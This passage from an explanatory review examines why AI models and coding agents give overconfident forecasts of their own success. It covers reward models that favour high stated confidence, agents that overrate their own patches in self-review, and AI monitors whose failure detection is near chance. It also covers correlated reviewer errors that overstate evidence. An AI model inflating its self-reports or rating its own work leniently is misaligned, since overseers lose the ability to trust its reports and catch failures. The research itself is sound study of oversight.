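Kalai and colleagues also point to GPT-4. Its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and less so afterwards. The comparison fits their account, but it concerns token probabilities rather than stated forecasts, and it can't separate the effect of right-or-wrong grading from the other effects of that training.

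If models guess only because a test rewards it, telling them that errors are costly should stop them. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The prompt stated how much credit the model would get for declining to answer. This is equivalent to a penalty $L$ for each error, with no credit for declining. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should then answer only if

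$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is above 90%. The models declined more often when the penalty was higher, but all four had negative scores at both penalties, so they would have scored better by never answering. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Knowing the penalty therefore didn't keep them from answering too often. The scores alone don't show whether the models were overconfident throughout or whether particular errors looked like right answers.

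### Reward models that favour high confidence

Another proposed cause is that training rewards models for stating high confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed reward models two copies of an existing answer, one with a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 added and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence rating, whether the answer was good or bad.

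Leng and colleagues also report that confidence ratings cluster near the top of the scale after RLHF, and that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse. Their results for Llama3-8B are less clear. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons, mainly because the model answered more questions correctly. Mean confidence can be estimated by adding ECE to the success rate. The estimate is exact if confidence is too high in every bin, and slightly too high otherwise. By this estimate, ordinary RLHF raised mean confidence in all twelve comparisons, but by at most about two percentage points. The model was already highly overconfident before RLHF.

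The effect was much larger when Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the same biased reward model. The table shows the estimated mean confidence for four question sets that Llama3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, with AUROC in brackets.

| Question set | Before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with confidence requests |
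|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 97% (0.61) | 98% (0.65) | 100% (0.50) |
| Common sense | 93% (0.59) | 94% (0.58) | 100% (0.51) |
| Common misconceptions | 87% (0.55) | 89% (0.54) | 99% (0.52) |
| Professional knowledge | 91% (0.52) | 91% (0.49) | 100% (0.50) |

This is fairly direct evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence when it scores stated confidence during training. It also shows how an upward shift in ratings can destroy resolution, because failures that used to get slightly lower ratings can't be distinguished from successes once almost every rating is at the top of the scale. The effect was smaller for Mistral-7B, the other model tested. Both models are small and old, and neither was doing long agentic tasks, so the experiment identifies a possible cause of overconfidence in current agents but doesn't show how much of it that cause explains.

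### Wrong answers that repeat

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree also misses some failures, as stated confidence does. The check works well when the model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, because its guesses vary, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nine attempts out of ten, the agreement looks like strong evidence for that answer.

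The experiment with four frontier models also gives some idea of how common this is. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the researchers had each model answer twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and decline if they didn't. The published scores imply that this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% of all questions to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, and Grok 4's from 47% to 15%, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 30% to 20%. About a third of the errors remained for the first three models and two thirds for Claude. Some may have remained because the model wrongly judged two different answers to be the same.

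*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four representative error-detection methods on wrong answers that a model kept repeating. All four had clear limitations on these answers, including methods that don't measure agreement between answers. *HACK* (2025) looked at wrong answers to questions for which the model had the right knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these answers had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found a range of 10% to 40%. In both papers, right answers were more likely than wrong ones to have high certainty, so certainty was informative, but no cut-off completely separated right answers from wrong ones.

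Kalai and colleagues' account also allows for this kind of error. A model may be unable to represent a task well, as when DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. It may also have learned a common misconception from its training text. In either case, asking the model again mostly reproduces the error.

A different model may not share the mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved error detection with a probe that also used a second model. But asking another model to review the work did not eliminate overconfidence in Kaddour and colleagues' small test on 25 tasks. GPT seemed to favour its own patches, with an average forecast of 74% for them and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini's average was 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. All four averages were too high, so favouritism towards a model's own patches can't be the main cause of the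 overconfidence.

Agreement between models can be just as misleading as agreement among one model's answers. Before the attempt, GPT, Gemini and Claude gave forecasts on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Much of this agreement comes from their shifted scales, since three models that rate nearly everything above 50% will agree on nearly everything.

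### When forecasts are too low

Underconfidence is the same scale error in the opposite direction, and recalibration fixes it in the same way. But recalibration cannot find unrecognised successes. For example, model B gives the same 0.7 rating to ten tasks that it completes and 40 that it fails, so recalibration cannot separate the ten from the 40.

Recent coding agents seem to underestimate their chances of success much less often than they overestimate them. Across Kaddour and colleagues' models and methods, 62% of forecasts on failing tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of forecasts on successful tasks were below 30%. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.5 three quarters of the way through the work, when its forecasts averaged 17% and its success rate was 27%. Its AUROC was 0.52, so raising its forecasts to the right average would not have shown which attempts would succeed. Right-or-wrong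 grading may contribute to the imbalance, because a model loses nothing for a wrong guess but gets no credit when it declines a question it could have answered.

Users may accept broken work when a model's forecasts are too high, and may check sound work or do the task by hand when the forecasts are too low. Underconfidence can also be harder to discover. If a user accepts a patch that fails, it may later cause a visible fault, which is a reason to trust the next high forecast less. But a task the user never delegates has no outcome to record, so the forecast can stay too low indefinitely. To recalibrate low forecasts, the user has to delegate some of those tasks anyway, preferably a random sample of the ones where failure would do little harm.

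## Which failure costs more when deciding whether to delegate

Whether to delegate a task depends on the stakes as well as the forecast. Suppose a user gains $g$ if a delegated task succeeds, loses $\ell$ if it fails, and gets 0 by not delegating it. If the chance of success is $p$, delegating has an expected payoff of $pg - (1-p)\ell$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

If a success saves one hour and a failure wastes an hour and a half, delegating saves time on average only when the chance of success is above 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If a failure wastes three hours, the threshold rises to 75%. Kalai and colleagues' rule for when a model should answer a question has the same form, but here the user decides, using only the model's forecast.

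### The same decision in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call this the cost–loss model. A user can pay $C$ for protection against bad weather, such as gritting a road, or go without and risk a loss $L$. If the probability of bad weather is $q$, the average loss without protection is $qL$, so protection is worthwhile when $q > C/L$. In delegation, failure corresponds to bad weather and keeping the task corresponds to protection. Compared with a successful delegation, keeping the task is worse by $g$ and a failed delegation is worse by $g+\ell$, so $C/L$ is $g/(g+\ell)$. The chance of failure is above this ratio exactly when the chance of success is below the delegation threshold.

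*Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) measures how much a forecast saves a user as a share of what perfect forecasts would save, compared with the best the user could do knowing only how often the event happens. A yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worth up to 40% of a perfect one to users with a cost–loss ratio near 0.3, but nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose the probability at which to act. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) found that for many users, probability forecasts were even worth more than a yes-or-no forecast made closer to the day. For the same reason, a user learns more by asking a model for its chance of success than by asking whether it can do the task.

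The advantage of probability forecasts depends on their calibration. Murphy showed in 1977 that reliable probability forecasts serve users at least as well as yes-or-no forecasts or the average rate, at every cost–loss ratio. Unreliable ones can serve some users worse than these alternatives, but the moderately unreliable forecasts Murphy examined kept their advantage at most or all ratios.

### Payoffs for models A, B and C

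Each model completes 50 of 100 tasks. A forecasts 0.5 on every task and C forecasts 0.9. B forecasts 0.95 on 50 tasks, of which it completes 40, and 0.7 on the other 50, of which it completes 10. The table shows what a user earns over the 100 tasks when each success gains 1.

| | Loss 0.5 (threshold 0.33) | Loss 1.5 (threshold 0.6) | Loss 3 (threshold 0.75) | Loss 7 (threshold 0.875) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
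| A | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at face value | 25 | −25 | 10 | −30 |
| B recalibrated | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| C at face value | 25 | −25 | −100 | −300 |
| C recalibrated | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect forecasts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a loss of 1.5 per failure, the user delegates every task to B and C, because all their forecasts are above the threshold, and loses 25 with each. A's forecast of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the user delegates nothing to A and neither gains nor loses. After recalibration, only the forecasts for B's better group are above the threshold. The user delegates those 50 tasks to B, which earns $40 - 10 \times 1.5 = 25$, and delegates nothing to C.

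A user who takes B's forecasts at face value earns more when failures cost 3 than when they cost 1.5, because the higher threshold of 0.75 happens to fall between B's two forecasts. The user therefore avoids the worse group without correcting the forecasts. A wrong forecast loses money only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the true success rate, because otherwise the user would make the same decision with the right number. This helps explain why moderate unreliability did little harm in Murphy's examples, and why C's large overconfidence costs the user nothing when a failure costs only 0.5.

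Overconfidence causes every loss in the table, and the losses can be far larger than any gain B's information could bring. But a short trial can usually prevent further losses. Suppose a user with a loss of 3 tries C on 20 tasks. The user loses 20 on average during the trial, and there is only about a 2% chance that C completes 15 or more and still looks good enough to use. Otherwise, the user can stop delegating to C. More trials won't make C's forecasts useful, though, because the forecasts can't show which half of its tasks to delegate.

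B's resolution limits it too. When each failure loses 7, even its better group, with a success rate of 80%, isn't worth delegating, because B's forecasts don't separate the group's ten failures from its successes. If B gave those ten tasks a different forecast, the user could delegate only the other 40 and earn 40, however large the loss per failure.

### What the Brier terms are worth

The payoffs depend on the threshold, but averaging them over many users gives a direct link to the Brier score. Let $g = 1-t$ and $\ell = t$, so that each user's threshold is $t$ and the total stake is 1. Delegating a task from a group with success rate $s_k$ then pays $s_k(1-t) - (1-s_k)t = s_k - t$ on average. Users who take the forecast $f_k$ at face value delegate if their threshold is below it. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average payoff per task is

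$$\int_0^{f_k} (s_k - t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s_k^2 - (f_k - s_k)^2\right].$$

Always forecasting the overall success rate $\bar{s}$ would earn $\bar{s}^2/2$. Averaging over the groups and subtracting this amount gives

$$\text{payoff above the constant forecast} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{resolution} - \text{reliability term}).$$

On average, these users therefore lose half the reliability term by taking the forecasts at face value, and recalibration could earn them at most half the resolution. On 100 tasks, they earn 4.5 more with recalibrated B than with the constant forecast, but 2.3 less with B at face value and 8 less with C. Richardson, crediting earlier work by Murphy, gives the result in another form: the Brier skill score equals the overall value of the forecasts to users with evenly spread cost–loss ratios.

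Real users probably aren't spread evenly across thresholds. The ratios that Richardson collected include 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.03 for drying raisins. In delegation, a ratio of 0.05 would mean a threshold of 95%. Users with such low ratios need forecasts that identify very safe tasks, and an average over all thresholds mostly reflects other users' needs. The European centre's forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06 but an AUROC-based skill score of 0.65. Nearly all the value went to users with low ratios, some of whom got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. Richardson treats the two scores as rough lower and upper bounds on value and recommends reporting both.

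### Models that choose their own tasks

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let the model itself decide whether to take on work. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python task that paid one dollar for correct code and cost one dollar for incorrect code. The model forecast its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw the result. The model could solve half the tasks, and the researchers ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Accepting everything or declining everything would have earned nothing on average, while perfect choices would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract.

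The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Their AUROC rose only slightly, so most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, although its AUROC hadn't improved and its average forecast had fallen only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

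Accepting fewer contracts isn't enough to make a profit, since a model that chose half of them at random would still earn nothing on average. The Sonnet models must already have had some information about which tasks they could solve, but it was of little use while they accepted too many. Model B is in the same position. On these terms, it would accept all 100 tasks and earn 0 if it took its estimates at face value, but it would earn 30 by declining the tasks it rated 0.7, with no change in AUROC. Model C would earn nothing however many tasks it declined.

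These profits may overstate what the same models would earn on ordinary work. The contracts left out every task that some models in the original comparison had solved and others had failed, and those tasks are the hardest to judge in advance.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its forecast chance of success was above some cut-off and declined them when it was below, though a model that accepts almost everything passes this test easily. The researchers also used the cut-offs to calculate how much each model seemed to value each level of profit. This value rose with profit for every model, as it should for a rational decision-maker, but any cut-offs strictly between 0% and 100% would produce that result.

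The cut-offs were generally above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. This would explain how a small drop in forecasts led to a large drop in acceptances. However, the prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so the high cut-offs could simply reflect those instructions. Either way, the high cut-offs partly made up for the overconfidence without making the forecasts much more accurate.

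A cut-off can also be too high. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose ability they had seen, to maximise the team's correct answers. Eight of the 11 models improved on their solo accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. On the factual questions, GPT-4o answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed the teammate too many questions they could have answered. Most models had some information about which questions they would get right, but the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in an earlier test was at most 0.32, compared with 0.6 for a user who delegates only B's better group. With so little information, a badly placed cut-off can easily cancel the benefit.

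### A score based on the decision

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, built the delegation decision into a measure of confidence called the Behavioral Alignment Score. For each threshold $t$, a correct answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, and declining to answer earns 0. The model answers if its forecast $f$ is at least $t$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a score of $f$ for a correct answer and $f + \ln(1-f)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is

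$$f + (1-p)\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest when $f = p$.

The Brier score averages over the same thresholds, but with a total stake of 1 for each user. BAS instead fixes the gain at 1, so users with high thresholds have much larger losses and more weight in the average. A failure after a 90% forecast of success scores −1.4, and one after a 99% forecast scores −3.6. At 100% the score would be minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues capped forecasts at 99.99%, which scores −8.2. Model A has a BAS of 0.15, B has 0.04 and C has −0.25. Recalibration raises B to 0.25 and C to 0.15.

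Two models with nearly the same ECE can have very different BAS scores. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium each answered about 20% correctly and had ECEs of 68% and 69%. Their confidence also ranked their answers almost equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence very close to 100%. This difference barely affects ECE. If a tenth of a model's answers were wrong at 99% confidence and its confidence in them rose to 100%, its ECE would increase by only 0.1 percentage points, but its BAS would fall by 0.46.

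That fall matters only to users with a threshold above 99%, for whom a failure loses more than 99 times what a success gains, because raising a forecast from 99% to 100% doesn't change anyone else's decision. The size of the fall also depends on the arbitrary cap of 99.99%. BAS is a good warning for someone automating work where one failure could be disastrous, but a user with a threshold of 60% would do better to calculate the payoff at 60%.

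Wu and colleagues also recalibrated five models' forecasts, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions to learn the correction and another 1,000 to test it. Llama's BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02, and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to 0.001. For GPT-oss-120B, 50 questions gave nearly all of the improvement. But always forecasting Llama's success rate of 19.4% would also score about 0.02, while perfect forecasts would score 0.19. After correction, all five models scored within about 0.01 of a constant forecast. Like model C's forecasts, theirs led to large losses when used uncorrected and were almost useless once corrected.

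Changing the prompt removed much of the loss and required no record of past results. Llama scored −0.25 when asked for three possible answers with a probability for each. Its accuracy and the ranking of its answers stayed about the same, so the benefit again came from lower forecasts.

### People who rely on AI confidence

A user who sees a forecast of 90% may take it literally, discount it or ignore it. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, cite research in which high AI confidence often increased people's trust even when the AI was inaccurate. Two experiments with human participants help separate the harms of the two failures. One varied average confidence, and the other varied how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

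Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Only 26% of the people shown the overconfident AI recognised the problem. That group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the calibrated group. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 in the calibrated group. Underconfidence was about as harmful, since the underconfident AI's group rejected more good advice and gained only 6.5 points.

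In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during a practice phase. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants followed less of the wrong advice. But they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results didn't improve significantly. A user who knows that the AI's confidence is too high still doesn't know how much to subtract, and participants seem to have taken the warning as a reason to doubt the answers as well. A gap of ten percentage points is also hard to notice. The far greater overconfidence of the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment would be easier to recognise if the user saw the results.

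In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied resolution instead. Each of 110 participants judged which of four colours had the most dots in a moving display, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's formula, shows what an ideal user would achieve if they knew the success rate behind every confidence level and were equally sure of all their own answers.

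| AI accuracy | AUROC of AI confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With feedback on every trial, people came within about four points of the ideal user. An AI that was right 55% of the time, but whose confidence almost perfectly separated its right and wrong answers, helped them more than a 66% accurate AI with an AUROC of 0.89 or lower. For a user who can do the work another way, good resolution can make up for a lower success rate. Li and Steyvers note that this doesn't hold when the person is only guessing. Such a person should always accept the AI's answer, so its confidence makes no difference.

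The benefit was small at moderate resolution. Raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 added two points to final accuracy, and with about 22 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents had AUROCs well below 0.76, so their users might gain very little even after learning to interpret the forecasts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found data sets on which an AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so practice couldn't help at all there.

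The two experiments used different tasks, so they can't show which failure is worse for people in general. They do suggest that feedback matters a great deal, and experiments provide far more of it than most work does. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied how people adjust to overconfident, underconfident and reversed AI confidence. In a session of about nine minutes, participants saw after each judgement whether they were right and how their bonus had changed. A software engineer may wait weeks to discover that an accepted patch was wrong, and may have forgotten the forecast by then.

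The company or team running the AI system is in a better position to learn from failures, because it can record every forecast and compare it with the result. It could then recalibrate the forecasts and show users those instead of adding a warning to the originals. In the photograph experiment without feedback or warnings, people who saw calibrated confidence gained the most from the AI's advice.

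## Which failure costs more when monitoring the work

Few users have time to check everything a model has done, but the model's self-forecasts can help them choose which results to check. How much harm overconfidence does depends on how users use the forecasts to make that choice.

### Fixed budgets and fixed thresholds

Suppose a user can review 50 of 100 finished tasks, starts with the lowest forecasts, and can always tell from a review whether the task failed. With model B, the user uses all 50 reviews on tasks with a forecast of 0.7 and finds 40 of the 50 failures. B's overconfidence doesn't affect this result, because lowering all its forecasts by the same amount would not change their order. Models A and C give every task the same forecast, so the user picks at random and finds 25 failures on average.

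Now suppose the user reviews every task with a forecast below 0.6. B and C never forecast that low, so the user reviews none of their tasks and misses all 50 of each model's failures. A forecasts 0.5 every time, so the user reviews all 100 of its tasks.

| Model | 50 reviews, lowest forecasts first | Review everything below 0.6 | The same threshold after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 failures found | 100 reviews, 50 failures found | 100 reviews, 50 failures found |
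| B | 40 failures found | no reviews | 50 reviews, 40 failures found |
| C | 25 failures found | no reviews | 100 reviews, 50 failures found |
| D | 10 failures found | 50 reviews, 10 failures found | 50 reviews, 40 failures found |

Only poor ranking hurts the user with a fixed budget, while a shifted scale also hurts the user with a fixed threshold.

Like the threshold for delegating, the threshold for reviewing depends on the stakes. A review is worth doing when the chance of failure is higher than the time a review takes divided by the time an uncaught failure wastes. If a review takes 24 minutes and an uncaught failure wastes an hour, the user should review tasks with more than a 40% chance of failure, meaning a forecast below 0.6. Reviewing all of A's tasks then takes 40 hours. Taking B's forecasts at face value loses 50 hours to uncaught failures, while recalibrating them lowers the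 total to 30 hours (20 for reviews and 10 lost to uncaught failures). B's overconfidence therefore wastes 20 hours, twice what its information can save compared with A. Reviewing the 50 tasks with B's lowest forecasts also brings the total to 30 hours, and the user needs no record of past results.

Even B's better group fails a fifth of the time. If a review costs less than a fifth as much as an uncaught failure, the least expensive policy is therefore to review everything, and B's information has no value.

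A fixed review budget doesn't grow when the model starts failing more often, and overconfidence can misdirect the reviews if the budget covers several models. Suppose the user has 50 reviews for A's and B's tasks together. A's forecasts of 0.5 are all lower than B's, so every review goes to A and the user finds about 25 failures. The same number of reviews in B's less confident group would have found 40.

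### What coding agents' forecasts add to review

Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents were overconfident and poor at ranking their own work. They attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of repository problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The agents solved between 22 and 35 of the tasks, but ordinary reviewing agents gave the finished patches an average chance of success of 61% to 77%.

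Ordinary reviewing agents gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of working, so a person who used 70% as a fixed threshold and checked only the patches below it would have missed nearly three quarters of the failures. Before the attempt and after either kind of review, the forecasts' Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, worse than the 0.17 to 0.23 from always forecasting the model's success rate.

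A fixed budget avoids the shift but depends on AUROC, shown here with the 95% intervals that Kaddour and colleagues give.

| Forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| Ordinary review of the patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Bug-hunting review | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

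Ranking patches by these forecasts would save a user very little work. If the forecasts for working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, checking the half of GPT's patches with the lowest ordinary-review forecasts would find about 35 of its 65 failures, compared with 32 or 33 for a random half. Even at an AUROC of 0.64, the user would find only about 40 of Claude's 73 failures, compared with 36 or 37 for a random half. The intervals are wide enough to include both no benefit and a fairly useful ranking.

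All three models' forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC when made before the attempt than after an ordinary review, perhaps because a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from risks that were clear earlier. But if timing made no difference, all three would still differ in the same direction at least a quarter of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that timing matters.

The best way to combine forecasts also depends on how the user decides what to review. Taking the higher of GPT's forecasts from before and after the attempt gave its best AUROC (0.68) but its worst expected calibration error (ECE, 0.44). Taking the lower one gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. The higher forecast looks better for deciding which patches to check first, and the lower one for selecting patches by a fixed threshold, although the AUROC difference may be due to chance.

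Forecasts made during the work could in principle let a user stop a failing attempt early. GPT's forecasts fell as the work went on in 71% of its attempts and Claude's in 97%, but they fell on successes and failures alike. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Claude's forecasts fell a little further on attempts that succeeded (46 percentage points) than on those that failed (38). They averaged 37% at the halfway point, so stopping any attempt with a forecast below 50% would probably have ended most of Claude's attempts, including many that would have succeeded.

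When the prompt told reviewers to look for bugs, they gave forecasts of 70% or more to 45% of failing patches, down from 72%. A fixed threshold would therefore catch more failures, even if the reviewers had only lowered all their forecasts.

For GPT, the bug-hunting prompt seems only to have shifted the confidence estimates, and recalibration did that better. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing this recalibration on separate tasks, so its near-perfect result may not carry over to new ones. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may also have helped separate failing patches from working ones, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, so a GPT user would pay more than double just to shift the estimates. A Claude or Gemini user might also get some information about which patches fail.

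### Newer agents and longer research tasks

The three models date from around the end of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Later studies give mixed results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 monitored about 200 agent runs for signs of failure or stagnation. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, and none was distinguishable from guessing. A simple logistic regression on the same parts of the runs reached 0.62 for failures.

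Agents that search the web to answer hard questions were much better at judging their own success, but only at the end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of research questions and asked for a confidence rating at every step. The final rating had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and all measures based on token probabilities were at or below 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

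Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction. On one question set, 87% of the runs contained an explicit switch to a new line of search, with an average of 8.5 switches per run, so an early rating may apply to a search that the agent soon abandons. Commands in a coding task leave lasting changes, which makes early mistakes harder to escape and should make early confidence more informative. On 89 command-line tasks, three models' ratings did have higher AUROCs halfway through (0.66 to 0.78), and their AUROCs at the end were 0.79 to 0.87.

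These results are far better than Kaddour and colleagues', even on coding. This may be because the agent doing the work rated itself, while Kaddour and colleagues used separate agents. The tasks may also have varied more in difficulty, and a high AUROC can come from separating easy questions from hard ones. That separation could still help a user with a queue of mixed questions.

For the research agents, too, a fixed threshold missed many wrong answers even though confidence ranked the answers well. Their final confidence averaged 65%, but they succeeded only about 31% of the time. Flagging every answer with confidence below 80% caught only 46% of the wrong answers, though 95% of the flagged answers were wrong. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. Halfway through the run, a threshold of 90% flagged nearly everything, and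 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on the ratings. One made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run, and the other restarted the task if the final confidence was below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested and on all three question sets.

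Anyone monitoring a run should also compare the model's forecasts with a simpler signal, how long the run has lasted. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied a small model in three simulated environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86, while the untrained model's stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.58. Long runs fail more often, so a forecast that merely falls over time can look informative when steps from all stages are pooled. Comparing forecasts made at the same step removes this effect.

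### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Instead of relying on a forecast, a user can have a model review the work. The simplest option is to ask the model that has just done it, in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this makes the review worse. Models' ratings of patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, but only 0.89 to 0.92 when the models had just written the patches, mainly because they rated wrong patches higher. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the effect.

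This bias harms both kinds of monitoring because it raises the average and also moves failures up the ranking. A user can avoid much of it by starting a new conversation for the review. Kaddour and colleagues already used separate reviewing agents, so the bias doesn't explain their low AUROCs. The 0.99 also suggests that Khullar and colleagues' patches were much easier to judge.

A fresh conversation doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model's training, and other models often share those mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different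 companies. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of reviewers provides. If $n$ reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if they were independent. The group is therefore worth

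$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. Ten small open-weight judges, asked which of two responses was better, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right more than 90% of the time on one test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at that correlation no number of reviewers could be worth more than 1.8.

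Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 4% of failures. With a correlation of 0.56, that share rises to $0.2^2 + 0.56 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 13\%$. The second reviewer still helps, but much less than the user might assume. Hossain and colleagues measured judgements of preferred responses, so the correlation for code review may differ.

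Agreement between forecasts can be misleading too. With the bug-hunting prompt, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed on 44% of tasks, down from 87% before the attempt, and were right on 38% of the tasks they agreed on, up from 13%. Kaddour and colleagues see this as productive disagreement that exposes real uncertainty, but lower forecasts alone could produce a similar change. Most attempts fail, so moving some forecasts below 50% makes more predictions right even if the reviewers have learned nothing about which patches fail. Three models that forecast 40% on every task would always agree and usually be right.

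A different reviewer can still catch some errors that the original model misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by another model found 56.7%. Some of this gain may come from the other model being a better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. A weaker outside reviewer scored no higher than the original model. This was a small study by one researcher, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

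Mixing strong and weak reviewers makes their errors more independent but doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding five open-weight judges to six stronger ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

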